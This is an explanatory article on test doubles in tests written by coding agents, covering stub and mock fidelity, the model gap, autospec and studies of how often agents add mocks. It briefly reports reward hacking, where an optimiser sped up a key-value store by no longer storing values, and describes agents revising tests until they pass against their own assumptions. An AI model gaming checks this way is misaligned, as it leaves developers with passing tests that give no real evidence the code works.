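# Mocks, stubs and integration boundaries in tests written by coding agents

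## What is a test double, and why do programmers use one?

A test double is software that stands in for something a program depends on, such as a database or a payment service, while a test runs. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, took the name from the stunt double in a film, who has to resemble the star only as closely as the scene requires. Programmers use doubles because the real dependency is often slow and sometimes costs money each time a test uses it.

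Coding agents now write test doubles too. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work with little human direction. In a single task, it may write a program, a double and the test that uses both. The test is evidence about the program only to the extent that the double behaves like what it replaces.

### The code under test and its boundaries

When a customer pays at an online shop, a checkout function adds up the basket, sends a request to a payment service run by another company, and writes the order to a database. In a test of the checkout function, that function is the code under test. The payment service and the database are its dependencies, which it calls but does not contain. The point where the function calls a dependency is an integration boundary. At the payment boundary, the function sends a card number and an amount, and receives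 an approval, a refusal or an error. The code on both sides has to use the same format for this data, and here a different company wrote each side.

To put a double at the boundary, the programmer needs a place in the code where one component can be swapped for another. Trenk and Bly call such a place a "seam" in *Test Doubles*, a chapter on testing practice at Google. The common way to make one is dependency injection. The checkout function receives its payment client (the code that sends requests to the payment service) from outside instead of creating it, so the running shop passes in the real client and the test passes in a double. In Python and JavaScript, a test can also overwrite a single function while the program runs, which makes dependency injection less important. Mocking frameworks, such as Mockito for Java and unittest.mock for Python, are libraries that create a double from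 a line or two of code in the test.

Even a crude double can be useful. In an example from Trenk and Bly, the double approves every charge, and the test submits an expired card. The code should refuse that card before it contacts the payment service, so it does not matter that the double would have approved it.

### Five kinds of double

Meszaros sorts doubles by what the test uses them for. In the shop they look like this:

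- A dummy fills a required slot and does nothing: a test of the basket total passes in an empty customer object that the function never reads.
- A stub returns prepared answers: a payment stub replies "approved" to every charge.
- A spy returns prepared answers and also records the calls it receives: a payment spy keeps the amount of each charge, and the test compares it with the basket total afterwards.
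- A mock holds a list of expected calls and fails the test when the real calls differ: a payment mock expects one charge of 40 euros and fails the test on a second.
- A fake has a simplified working implementation: a fake database keeps orders in memory, so the test can save an order and read it back.

The Clean Code Blog (2014) treats a mock as a kind of spy, a spy as a kind of stub, and a stub as a kind of dummy. It classes fakes separately because only they contain business behaviour. Meszaros classifies doubles slightly differently. He hardly counts the dummy as one, and he insists that a mock is more than a stub with checks added, because the test uses it for another purpose. A stub controls what the code under test receives from its dependency, while a mock or a spy observes what the code sends out.

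In everyday use, "mock" covers all five kinds, and "to mock" means to replace a dependency with any of them. Trenk and Bly avoid the word for that reason. Usage also varies in the formal literature. A table in *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, Meszaros's comparison of the terms, shows other authors using "fake", "dummy" and "mock" for what he calls a stub. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of the doubles that AI systems write, uses the words for a single double and its parts. The "mock object" is the replacement itself, the "stubs" are its prepared answers, and the "mock assertions" are the checks on how the code called it.

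An assertion is a statement in a test that must be true for the test to pass. An outcome assertion checks the result of the code under test, for instance that checkout reports an order as paid. A mock assertion checks which calls the code made to a double, with what arguments and how often.

### What is real in each kind of test

Programmers name tests by how much of the system they check, and the amount of real software in the test usually grows with it.

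| Test | What it checks | What is real in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One function or class | The checkout function; the database and payment service are usually doubles |
| Integration test | A few components working together | The checkout function and a running database; the payment service is often still a double |
| Contract test | Both sides of one boundary, against one written record of requests and responses | The checkout function in one run, the payment service in another |
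| End-to-end test | The whole running system, as a customer would use it | The web page, the checkout function and the database, and sometimes the payment service |

In *Larger Testing*, another chapter from Google, Graves describes the kind of contract test that starts from the caller. The shop's programmers write a double of the payment service that gives a certain response to a certain request. The payment company then sends the same request to its real service in its own test and checks that the response matches, so the two programs never have to run together.

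The other categories have no sharp boundaries. In Google's *Testing Overview*, "unit" refers to the code a test validates, not all the code it executes, so a unit test may run real dependencies. An end-to-end test may also contain a double. Graves advises against automated tests that call another company's live service, since that company may not offer a shared test environment and may charge for the traffic. As a very rough guide, Google aims for 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. The overview also says that unit tests cannot verify a contract between two systems developed by different teams.

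Coverage is one of two measures of test quality that recur in research on doubles. It is the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, so tests that run 90 of 100 lines give 90% coverage, whether or not those lines do the right thing.

Mutation testing puts small deliberate faults into the code, usually one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. If a fault makes no test fail, the tests may not be checking that part of the code's behaviour.

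### The case for doubles

The most obvious benefit of a test double is speed. Meszaros describes tests that took several seconds each to write to and read from a real database, so developers ran them less and less often. On one project, his team replaced the database with in-memory tables, and the tests ran 50 times faster. Trenk and Bly remark that one extra second per test may be reasonable for five tests but not for 500. A coding agent that runs the tests after each edit waits just as long as a person would.

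Doubles also make results repeatable. Meszaros gives the case of a function that displays the current time and should show the word "Midnight" at twelve. With the real system clock, a test for that word passes only at midnight. The test could calculate the expected answer from the current time, but it would then repeat much of the logic it is checking, and the midnight case would still go untested during the day. A stub in place of the clock returns 00:00 on every run. Networks cause a similar problem because a remote server may be overloaded or its content may change. Trenk and Bly warn that when tests sometimes fail for such reasons, developers start to distrust the results and ignore failures.

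Programmers also use test doubles to keep tests from having real effects outside the test. A test that charged a card through a live payment service would incur a transaction fee on every run, and a test of the full checkout might send a confirmation to a customer or an order to the warehouse.

Rare errors are the strongest reason to use a test double instead of a real service. The shop has to cope with a payment service that stops responding halfway through a purchase, but the programmer cannot make the real service do that on request. A stub can raise the error at whichever call the programmer chooses. Meszaros calls this kind of stub a Saboteur. Trenk and Bly, who otherwise prefer real dependencies, grant that stubs can simulate errors that a real implementation or a fake might not be able to produce.

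Programmers also use test doubles because the dependency might not exist yet, or might need a long chain of other objects before it will work. In one of Meszaros's examples, a test of an invoice needs a customer, who needs an address, which needs a city, which needs a state, although the invoice uses only the customer's tax or delivery zone. A stub that returns the zone replaces the whole chain. *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (2025), a study of developers' questions on the forum Stack Overflow, adds other reasons: slow tests, the cost of setting up databases and web services, and the need for complete control over external systems.

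Meszaros advises keeping at least one test that uses the real connection instead of a double, because tests with doubles run the code in a configuration that customers will never use. He also says beginners often make the mistake of replacing part of the code that the test is meant to check. Programmers have long disagreed about how often to use doubles.

### A fault that the result does not show

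Doubles can do more than make a test convenient. Ning and colleagues illustrate this with a payment method named `charge`, which sends a card number and an amount to a bank and returns true if the bank authorises the payment. The method may try again only if the bank fails to reply in time, and it may make at most three attempts in total.

The test replaces the bank client with a double that raises a timeout error on the first call and returns true on the second. The test then charges 150 to a card and makes two assertions. The outcome assertion checks that `charge` returns true. The mock assertion checks that `charge` called the double exactly twice, with that card and amount.

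A correct version of `charge` loops at most three times. The first time, the double raises the timeout error, and the method catches it and continues the loop. The second time, the double returns true, so the method also returns true, which ends the loop, and both assertions pass.

The faulty version stores the bank's reply in a variable, continues the loop, and returns the variable only after the third round. The first round ends in a timeout as before, and the second sets the variable to true. In the third round, the method calls the bank again for a payment that the bank has already authorised. The test defines no third response, so Mockito repeats the last one and the variable stays true. `charge` returns true, and the outcome assertion passes as it did for the correct version. The mock assertion fails because the double received three calls instead of two.

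With a real bank, the extra call might reserve the money twice, depending on how the bank treats repeated requests. The faulty version would also ask again if the bank refused the card in the first round, although the rule allows a retry only after a timeout.

A different stub would have revealed the fault in the returned result. If the third prepared reply had been a refusal, the faulty version would have overwritten the approval and returned false. But a programmer would have to suspect a third call before preparing a reply to it, whereas the expected count of two calls follows directly from the rule to retry once after a timeout and then stop.

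Trenk and Bly generally prefer outcome assertions, but make an exception for cases like this, where the number or order of calls affects whether the program behaves properly. Their example is a cache, which is meant to reduce the number of calls to a database. Otherwise, they would use mock assertions only for calls that change something outside the program, such as saving a record or sending an email. Authorising a payment is such a call. When a call only fetches information, an outcome assertion can check the result of the code using that information.

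Trenk and Bly also note that even a well-chosen mock assertion confirms only that the code made the expected calls, not that those calls achieve anything. The bank test shows that `charge` handles a timeout error correctly, but the programmer wrote into the stub the assumption that the real bank client raises this error when the bank is slow.

### When one coding agent writes the code, the double and the test

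The expected count of two is useful because it comes from the payment rule, not the code. If someone had written the faulty loop first and then counted its calls to fill in the assertion, they would have written three, and the test would have passed. Graves describes such tests as verifying that code is "Working as implemented" instead of "Working as intended".

People make this mistake too. Graves reports that engineers at Google write almost all the unit tests for their own code and define the mocks themselves, usually without having written the dependency and sometimes with a wrong idea of how it behaves. At Google, though, at least one other engineer reviews the change.

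A coding agent can go through all of these steps in one run before anyone looks at the result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file in 83.6% of its tasks on a benchmark of software issues, and warns that wrong expectations in such tests can misdirect the repair. The agent also generates the test from text that includes the code it has just written. A fault in that code may then reappear as a matching fault in the test, which *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) calls "error propagation". The paper argues that a model is likely to rely on similar assumptions for the code and the test, so the test is not an independent check.

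If a coding agent misunderstands a dependency, it can write the same mistake into both the code and the test double, and the test will still pass. Suppose the real bank client returns an empty reply when the bank is slow, but the agent believes it raises a timeout error. The agent writes a loop that catches the error, a stub that raises it, and an assertion that expects two calls. The test passes, but the loop won't encounter the client's actual behavior until the real bank is slow. The agent can also revise a failing test until it passes, but this only makes the code, the double and the test agree with one another. Ning and colleagues found that agents' doubles ran more reliably than those of plain language models but weren't consistently more faithful. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) states that tests with mocks depend on those mocks matching the real implementations.

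## How can a test pass against a double when the real connection fails?

A test with a double shows that the code works if the dependency behaves as the double does. It gives no evidence that the dependency behaves that way, because the real dependency never runs. An error in the double can therefore hide an error in the code, as in the following payment test.

### A payment of 25 euros

Suppose a payment company supplies a Python client with a method `create_charge(amount, currency)`. The amount has to be a whole number of cents, so 25 euros is 2500. If the payment goes through, the method returns a reply whose `status` field holds the word "succeeded". A coding agent that has not read the company's documentation writes this function and test:

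```python
def pay(client, euros):
    reply = client.create_charge(amount=euros, currency="eur")
    return reply.status == "ok"

def test_pay():
    client = MagicMock()
    client.create_charge.return_value.status = "ok"
    assert pay(client, 25.00)
    client.create_charge.assert_called_once_with(amount=25.00, currency="eur")
```

`MagicMock`, the general-purpose double in Python's mocking library, accepts any call with any arguments. The third line of the test sets the status of the double's reply to "ok". The function sends 25.00, receives "ok", compares it with "ok" and returns true, so the outcome assertion passes. The mock assertion also passes, because the double received the amount and currency that the agent wrote into the test.

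The real service would either refuse 25.00, because the amount must be a whole number of cents, or drop the decimals and charge the customer 25 cents. If a programmer fixes this by multiplying the amount by 100, the service charges the full 25 euros and replies "succeeded", but `pay` compares that reply with "ok" and returns false. The customer then sees a message that the payment failed, and may pay again.

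Adding another assertion would not help if it came from the same assumptions. Even an assertion with the correct expected value can miss a wrong type. In Python, `25.00 * 100` gives 2500.0, which equals 2500, so a mock assertion that expects 2500 would pass even though a strict service might reject a number with a decimal point.

The test also fails when someone fixes the code. If `pay` sends 2500 and checks for "succeeded", both assertions fail. An agent that treats the existing test as correct may then put the fault back.

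### What the passing test establishes

A passing test that uses a double shows only that the code produces the right result when it gets the double's responses. The code can still fail with the real service if that service responds differently to the same requests.

Trenk and Bly use "fidelity" for how closely a double's behaviour resembles that of the real implementation, and they require it only for the behaviour a test depends on. In their example, a fake for a hashing function, which turns any input into a short code, may produce different codes from the real function if the tests depend only on different inputs having different codes. Similarly, a payment double can answer in a millisecond when the real service takes a second, unless the test is about speed.

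In an excerpt from *xUnit Test Patterns* on InformIT, Meszaros requires less of a double. It only has to provide the same API as the real component, meaning the same methods for the code to call. That is enough to make the test run. The double in the payment test meets this condition, since `create_charge` exists and takes those two arguments, but the test is still misleading.

Trenk and Bly explain that stubs are especially weak here because they copy part of a dependency's contract into the test, and the test doesn't check that the copy is right. For example, a stub might return 3 when the code asks a calculator to add 1 and 2. Anyone can see that 3 is correct, but few readers of a test know from memory which status word a payment company uses.

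### The model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a more general form of this problem. The authors, a group at UC Berkeley that includes Ion Stoica, treat programming as a loop. A developer or agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator judges P against the requirements R under a model M of the environment in which the program will run. "Model" here means a set of assumptions about that environment, not an AI model. The loop ends when

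`E(P, R, M) = pass`

The real environment, W, does not appear in the formula. The model gap is the difference between M and W, and the requirement gap is the difference between R and what people want from the program.

A test double is part of M. In the payment test, the service in M accepts 25.00 and replies "ok", while the real service in W needs 2500 and replies "succeeded". Krentsel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a test's API stub ignores rate limits (caps on how many requests a client may send in a given time).

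Checking the code more thoroughly under the same M does not catch the failure with the real connection. Even with a valid proof that `pay` returns true whenever the service replies "ok", the shop would still report successful payments as failures.

The paper distinguishes two ways in which agents get wrong programs accepted. In one, reward hacking, the agent's search settles on a program that scores well because the requirements or the model leave something out. The main example is a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name. An optimiser made it about six times faster by no longer storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on request. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, points out that the store had both a model gap and a requirement gap, and that fixing one would not necessarily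 have fixed the other. A test double can leave the same kind of gap. If a stub always returns order number 7, a function that ignores its input and always uses 7 will pass.

The payment example is closer to what Krentsel and colleagues call hallucination, in which the agent works from an assumption that is false in W. They expect a test grounded in the real environment to catch an invented API immediately. Hallucination leads to a wrong acceptance only if the evaluator relies on the same assumption or has no check that would detect it. An agent that writes a double from its own mistaken assumption builds that assumption into the evaluator.

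Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that the model gap is closed, because adding detail to M leaves open whether the larger M is accurate. They make an exception for bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where M can include every possible pair of inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also holds that verification alone cannot close the model gap, and uses evidence from the running system to revise what the tests check against. The Berkeley argument rests on reasoning and a handful of incidents, so it gives no estimate of how often doubles give misleading results. For a particular double, it is easier to ask which behaviours of the real dependency the code relies on and whether the double reproduces them.

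### Where doubles and real dependencies differ

The simplest mismatch is a method or field that the real object does not have. Suppose the agent writes `if reply.paid:` but the real reply has no `paid` field. `MagicMock` creates the field when the code first reads it, and Python treats the new object as true, so the test continues as if the customer had paid. The real reply would raise an error. The Python documentation's *unittest.mock* page describes how this also happens in code that was once correct. A programmer renames a method, other code still uses the old name, and that code's tests pass because a mock accepts either name. The page warns that "your tests can all pass even though your code is broken".

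In other cases the double has the right names but the wrong data. The euros and cents differ in unit and type. The shape of a response can also differ. A stub for `list_orders` might return a plain list, while the real service returns a dictionary with the list under the key "data". A Python loop over a dictionary goes through its keys, so the code receives the string "data" instead of an order.

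Doubles of remote services often leave out the inconvenient parts of a service's behaviour:

- **Errors:** a stub returns false for a refused card, but the real client raises an exception that the code does not catch.
- **Timeouts:** the stub replies immediately, so the test never reaches the code for a slow reply.
- **Paging:** the stub returns three orders at once, but the real service sends at most 100 per request. A shop with 250 orders gets a sales report that omits 150 of them, and no error appears.
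- **Rate limits:** the double accepts 1,000 product updates in a second, but the real service starts to refuse them after the first 100.

Meszaros calls a stub that supplies valid values a Responder and one that raises errors a Saboteur. A test suite with only Responders will not exercise the error handling. Adding a Saboteur helps only if it fails in the same way as the real service, and the programmer has to find out how the service fails from somewhere other than the test.

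Databases are hard to imitate in tests because they keep data between calls and enforce rules about it. Trenk and Bly note that a stub cannot store state, so a test cannot save an item through it and read the same item back. A fake can do that, but it may not enforce the database's rules. Their example is a database that reports an error when the code saves an item under an existing ID. A fake built on a Python dictionary would overwrite the first item without reporting an error, unless its author had added the check.

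A fake can also easily leave out transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes permanent together, usually when the program issues a "commit". If the checkout function writes an order but never commits it, a fake that stores orders in a dictionary still holds the order, and the test can read it back. A real database discards the order when the connection closes.

Some projects use an in-memory database as the fake, such as SQLite in tests when production runs PostgreSQL. The two databases use different dialects of SQL. SQLite's `LIKE` operator ignores the case of English letters by default, while PostgreSQL's is case-sensitive. A test that searches for "shoes" would therefore find "Running Shoes" and pass, even though the same search would miss it in production.

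A double can also be accurate at first and become wrong later. If the payment company adds the status "processing" for bank transfers but the stub still returns "succeeded", the tests pass even though the code has no rule for the new status. Contract tests are one way to detect such drift. The Google Testing Blog's *Testing on the Toilet* (2018) advises programmers not to create their own fake unless they can keep it in sync with the real service, and says that the service's owners usually maintain the fake. A coding agent that writes a fake in the middle of a task can rarely keep it in sync, because it may not learn that the service has changed or have a later task in which to update the fake.

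Finally, a component can pass all its tests without being connected to the application. Suppose an agent writes a refund handler and a test that creates the handler and calls it directly, using a double that matches the payment service in every respect. The test passes, but in the running shop the "Refund" button leads to an error page because the agent never added the handler to the list of web addresses that the application serves. Dependency injection allows a similar omission, since the test supplies a payment client and the code that starts the shop may not. The Python documentation recommends having integration tests as well as unit tests because there is plenty of room for bugs in how the units are "wired together".

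### What a specification-checked mock can catch

Python can build a double from the real class, which removes some of these mismatches. The feature is called autospec. In the payment test it takes a change to one line:

```python
client = create_autospec(PaymentClient, instance=True)
```

The new double has the same methods as `PaymentClient`, with the same signatures (lists of arguments). Python raises an `AttributeError` if the code or the test uses a method that the class does not have, and a `TypeError` if a call does not match the method's signature. The table shows what happens when the agent makes the same mistake in the code and in the test.

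| Mistake in both code and test | With `MagicMock` | With autospec |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt method, `create_chrage` | Test passes | `AttributeError` |
| Missing `currency` argument | Test passes | `TypeError` |
| Argument called `price` instead of `amount` | Test passes | `TypeError` |
| Amount and currency in the wrong order, without their names | Test passes | Test passes |
| 25.00 instead of 2500 | Test passes | Test passes |
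| "ok" instead of "succeeded" | Test passes | Test passes |
| Field `reply.paid`, which does not exist | Test passes | Test passes |

Autospec copies names and signatures from the class, so it can't check the unit of an amount or the wording of a status, which are not in the signature. The reply is also an ordinary mock, because the definition of `create_charge` does not specify which fields the reply has.

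Type annotations would not change this. If the company had declared `amount: int`, autospec would still accept 25.00, because Python does not enforce type annotations at runtime. A separate type checker could flag 25.00, but it would accept 25, and the customer would pay 25 cents.

The Python documentation lists further limits of autospec. Python objects often get some of their attributes only when the program creates them, in a method called `__init__`. Autospec doesn't find these attributes on the class, so it raises an error when correct code uses them. The easiest remedy is to set the missing attribute by hand in the test, but autospec also lets a test set attributes that the real object never has, unless the test uses the stricter option `spec_set=True`. Autospec also doesn't restrict attributes that start as `None`, the value Python uses for "no value". If a `Shop` class starts with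 `payments = None`, autospec puts an ordinary mock there, and any call on `shop.payments` succeeds.

The library also has a `seal` function, which stops a mock from creating new attributes once the test has set it up. This catches calls to methods that the test never prepared. However, `seal` does not check the mock against the real class, so it misses a misspelled name that appears in both the code and the test.

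Autospec's usefulness depends on who wrote the class. If the payment company publishes `PaymentClient`, the double matches the version of the client on the programmer's machine, but it won't reflect changes the company makes only on its servers. If the agent wrote `PaymentClient` as a thin layer over web requests, autospec copies the agent's own design, and the test never runs those requests. Within those limits, autospec is an easy way to catch invented method names, but the values the double returns still have to come from the company's documentation or a real response.

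### Tests that replace the code they are meant to check

In all the cases so far, the test at least ran the code under test. Some tests do not even do that:

```python
def test_basket_total():
    shop = Shop()
    shop.basket_total = MagicMock(return_value=40)
    total = shop.basket_total(["shirt", "shoes"])
    assert total == 40
```

The third line replaces the method the test is named after. The fourth line calls the replacement, which returns 40, and the last line checks that 40 equals 40. The real `basket_total` could add the prices wrongly, ignore every second item or raise an error on its first line, and the test would still pass because Python never runs the real method. Meszaros warns of such "tests that test the wrong software".

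This test has a fault that Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the requirements under conditions the model already covers. A more accurate double would not improve the test. Unlike the model gap, the evaluation gap can in principle be closed from inside the loop. Here the programmer can delete the third line and let the real method add up the prices.

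The mistake is harder to see when the test calls the real function but uses doubles for all the code that produces the result. Trenk and Bly show a class that sorts numbers with one of two sorting algorithms. The test gives the class a double for each algorithm and checks that the class called the right one with 3, 1 and 2. Neither double can sort, so the test cannot check whether the numbers end up in order. They prefer a test that gives the class real algorithms and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3.

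Another example is a test called `creditCardIsCharged`, which stubs five replies for the steps of a payment, including a reply of false to the `pay` call. Its only assertion is that the code called `pay` with the right card and amount. A test with this name can therefore pass even though its stub never reports a successful payment. The improved version gets the most recent charge from a fake card server and compares it with 500.

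Asserting a value that comes from a stub is sometimes fine. In another of Trenk and Bly's tests, a stub returns three transactions, and the code has to count them to produce the expected answer, 3. By contrast, suppose a function `get_order` returns whatever the database client gives it. If the stub returns a certain order and the test checks for that same order, the test shows only that the function passed it along. The real query might fetch another customer's order.

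Real tests often fall between these cases. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* reproduces one from MLflow, an open-source machine-learning tool, to illustrate how mocks appear in commits. The test is meant to check whether users can leave out the inputs when they supply a trace, a record of an earlier run. It replaces `mlflow.evaluate` with a mock, calls a second function that relies on it, and asserts only that `mlflow.evaluate` was called. A pass is some evidence that users can leave out the inputs, because it shows that the second function did not reject the data before making the call. But the test would still pass if the real `mlflow.evaluate` could not handle data without inputs.

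### Why coverage can look healthy

The test of `pay` runs both lines of the function, so `pay` has 100% coverage even though both lines are wrong. Coverage usually excludes the payment company's client, because projects measure only their own code.

Coverage also combines the lines run by separate tests, so it can reach 100% even if no test runs the connection between two components. Suppose a shop's checkout tests replace the inventory code with a double, and its inventory tests call the inventory functions directly. Together they run every line, so the report shows 100% coverage. But if the checkout code calls `reserve(product_id, quantity)` and the inventory code defines the function as `reserve(quantity, product_id)`, no test runs that call against the real function. When a customer orders two units of product 5013, the shop reserves 5,013 units of product 2.

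Doubles make high coverage easier to reach. A stub can raise an exception on demand, which runs the lines that handle it. Those lines count as covered even if the real client reports the problem without raising that exception.

If a test instead replaces the function it is meant to check, the real function's lines do not run, and the coverage report should show them as uncovered. But the report will show them as covered if any other test runs them, even one that never checks the function's result. For instance, a test of the order email might call the real `basket_total` and assert only that the shop sent a message.

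Mutation testing is a stricter measure. It exposes the problem in `test_basket_total`, because that test still passes when the real method contains a deliberate fault. But it misses the problem in the payment test. If a mutation tool changes `== "ok"` to `!= "ok"`, or changes the amount that `pay` sends, the test fails, so the tool rates `pay` as well tested. The tool changes only the code, so it can't detect that the double in the payment test is wrong too.

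## Do coding agents use test doubles more than people do?

In public code from 2025, coding agents added test doubles somewhat more often than other contributors, but the gap almost disappeared in projects where agents did little of the work. Andre Hora and Romain Robbes measured it in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, which they present as the first study of doubles in agents' tests.

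### How Hora and Robbes counted

Hora and Robbes counted commits in GitHub repositories. They started with 114,098 active repositories, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They kept the 2,168 whose main language was Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and which contained a file or folder for Claude, Copilot or Cursor, such as CLAUDE.md. These repositories had 1,254,878 commits in 2025.

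The study counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author field named a coding agent. This gave 48,563 agent commits, and a manual check of 500 of them found no errors. There were 169,361 test commits, meaning commits that added or changed a file whose name or folder marked it as a test.

To find doubles, they searched the changed test files for names that contain "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake", "dummy" or "monkeypatch". They counted `patch` only in the forms that Python's mocking library uses. Their paper uses "mock" in its everyday sense, to mean any kind of double. They counted a test commit as adding a double if its added lines contained at least one such name that its deleted lines did not. In total, 44,900 commits met this condition.

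Hora and Robbes checked 100 of those commits, ten from each of ten repositories, and found a precision of 94%. Precision is the share of flagged commits that belong in the group, so it does not account for doubles that the search missed. For example, `jest.fn()` creates a double in the JavaScript framework Jest, but if a test stores it as `sendEmail`, none of the search words appears. The search would also miss a fake database called `InMemoryOrders`.

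### The main result

Agents added test doubles in 36% of their test commits (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% for other contributors (40,966 of 158,326).

An odds ratio compares the two groups by dividing the commits that added doubles by those that did not:

`agents: 3,934 / 7,101 = 0.554`

`others: 40,966 / 117,360 = 0.349`

`odds ratio: 0.554 / 0.349 = 1.59`

The odds for agents were therefore about 1.6 times as high, while the percentage was about 1.4 times as high (36% versus 26%). A chi-squared test suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test assumes that commits are independent, and commits in the same project often share authors and habits.

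The 36% in the paper's abstract is a share of the agent commits that changed tests, although the abstract's wording is "36% of commits made by coding agents add mocks to tests". Of all agent commits, about 8% added doubles to tests, compared with about 3% for other contributors. This gap arises both because agents changed tests more often (in 23% of their commits, against 13%) and because they added doubles more often when they did.

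How often agents change tests depends on the agent and the task. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes, by five agents. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. However, all the January pull requests came from Devin, and more than two thirds of the July ones came from OpenAI's Codex. Devin's share rose only from 31% to 34%, while Codex's rose from 31% in May to 58% in July. Depending on the agent, 30% to 58% of pull requests for new features added or changed tests, compared with at most 13% of those for documentation.

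*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives a similar figure for Java and Python, where 49.6% of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed the program also changed its tests. Neither figure comes with a human comparison or shows how many of the tests used doubles.

### Does the gap hold within projects?

The ten-percentage-point gap might come from differences between projects. If agents do most of their work in projects that already use many doubles, they will seem to prefer doubles even if they only follow each project's existing practice. Agent use does vary widely between projects. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) studied ten TypeScript projects and found that agents wrote 1.9% of the commits that added tests in one project and all of them in another.

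A later study of Java projects shows how much it can matter to account for repository and pull request size. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 repositories. Overall, 60.1% of pull requests with an agent's involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those without. Within the same repository and at equal size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for pull requests with an agent's involvement.

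Hora and Robbes also split 461 repositories, each with at least ten test commits, by the number of agent commits and compared the groups. The last two rows of the table show the results as medians across repositories. The figures for other contributors by language are the published totals minus the agents' commits.

| Test commits that added doubles | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories | 36% | 26% |
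| Python | 37% | 28% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 35% | 24% |
| Repositories created in 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| Median repository with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| Median repository with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

The gap appears in each language group, so the mix of languages does not explain it. The gap is about half as large in repositories created in 2025, where other contributors used doubles more and agents used them slightly less.

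To judge the size of the difference within repositories, Hora and Robbes used Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two sets of numbers overlap. In its standard form, it pairs every repository's percentage for agents with every repository's percentage for other contributors:

`delta = share of pairs where agents are higher − share where they are lower`

A delta of 1 means agents are higher in every pair, and 0 means neither group tends to be higher. For the 179 repositories with more agent activity, delta was 0.252, which Hora and Robbes call small. Without ties, agents would be higher in about 63% of pairs and lower in about 37%.

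For the 282 repositories with less agent activity, delta was 0.002, or almost exactly even. A significance test that compared agents and others within each repository still gave a p-value of 0.0029, but Hora and Robbes do not consider the difference meaningful. The percentages for agents are also rough here, because agents made only five test commits in the median repository of this group, where one commit more or less would change that repository's percentage by 20 points.

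It is unclear why the gap is larger where agents are more active. Developers who use an agent only occasionally may review its tests more closely, or there may be too little data from their repositories to reveal a real gap. The share also varies widely between projects. Among the ten repositories with the most agent commits that added doubles, it ranged from 14% in liam, a tool that draws database diagrams, to 70% in Home Assistant, a home-automation system whose instructions for agents include mocking external services.

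### Do agents prefer one kind of double?

Hora and Robbes also compared the kinds of test double in the 496 repositories where agents had added at least one. They counted a kind as used by a group if its name appeared in at least one of that group's commits.

| Repositories where the name appeared | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| "mock" | 95% | 91% |
| "fake" | 32% | 57% |
| "spy" | 33% | 51% |
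| "dummy" | 19% | 40% |

They conclude that agents use a narrower range of doubles. But a group with more commits in a repository has more chances to use each kind. In the median repository with less agent activity, agents made one commit that added doubles and other contributors made 12. If one in ten such commits contained a spy, whoever wrote it, the chance of finding at least one spy would be 10% for the agents and 72% for the others. In repositories with more agent activity, the medians were 10 and 13, so the distortion would be much smaller.

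A double's name also doesn't reliably show what it does. A `MagicMock` that only returns a prepared answer is a stub in Meszaros's terms, but the search counts it as a mock because of the library's name. The 95% therefore reflects the names mocking libraries use as well as the agents' choices, and it does not show that agents write more mock assertions.

### What else could produce the gap?

A commit counts if it adds at least one new name, so larger commits are more likely to count. If every new test had a 10% chance of using a double, a commit with three new tests would count 27% of the time and one with four would count 34%, even if their authors had the same habits. Hora and Robbes did not adjust for commit size. In the Java data of Milanese and colleagues, pull requests involving an agent had a median of 93 changed lines, compared with 52 for the others.

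If a programmer edits the return value of an existing `MagicMock`, the name appears in both the deleted and added lines, so the commit does not count unless it also introduces another name. A commit that adds a new test with the same double usually does count. In Java, pull requests involving an agent added tests more often (odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58) and modified them less often (0.70 to 0.76). If agents in the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects worked the same way, part of the gap would come from adding more tests.

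Naming habits could have a similar effect. If an agent names a double `mockClient` and a developer names the same object `client`, the agent's double is easier to detect. Hora and Robbes report one precision figure for all commits, so we can't tell whether the search works equally well on agents' and developers' commits.

Other errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The comparison group is every commit without a trace of an agent, so it includes work by developers who used an agent without crediting it. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) concludes that a significant amount of agent activity is still undetected. If a fifth of the comparison group were hidden agent work, and 36% of those commits added doubles, the true figure for people would be about 23% instead of 26%. Hidden agent work might also explain the smaller gap in repositories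 created in 2025.

The agent group is mixed as well, because a commit with Claude as co-author may contain tests that a person wrote. Yoshimoto and colleagues were stricter and counted a commit as an agent's only if agents had written every line of the tests it added. They did not measure test doubles, so the effects of the two rules cannot be compared.

### Is this over-mocking?

Over-mocking means replacing so much that a test no longer gives evidence about the behaviour it is meant to check. Hora and Robbes counted whether a commit added a double, which doesn't measure over-mocking. A commit that adds a stub to simulate a bank timing out counts the same as one that adds a double for the function under test, and a commit with one double counts the same as one with fifty.

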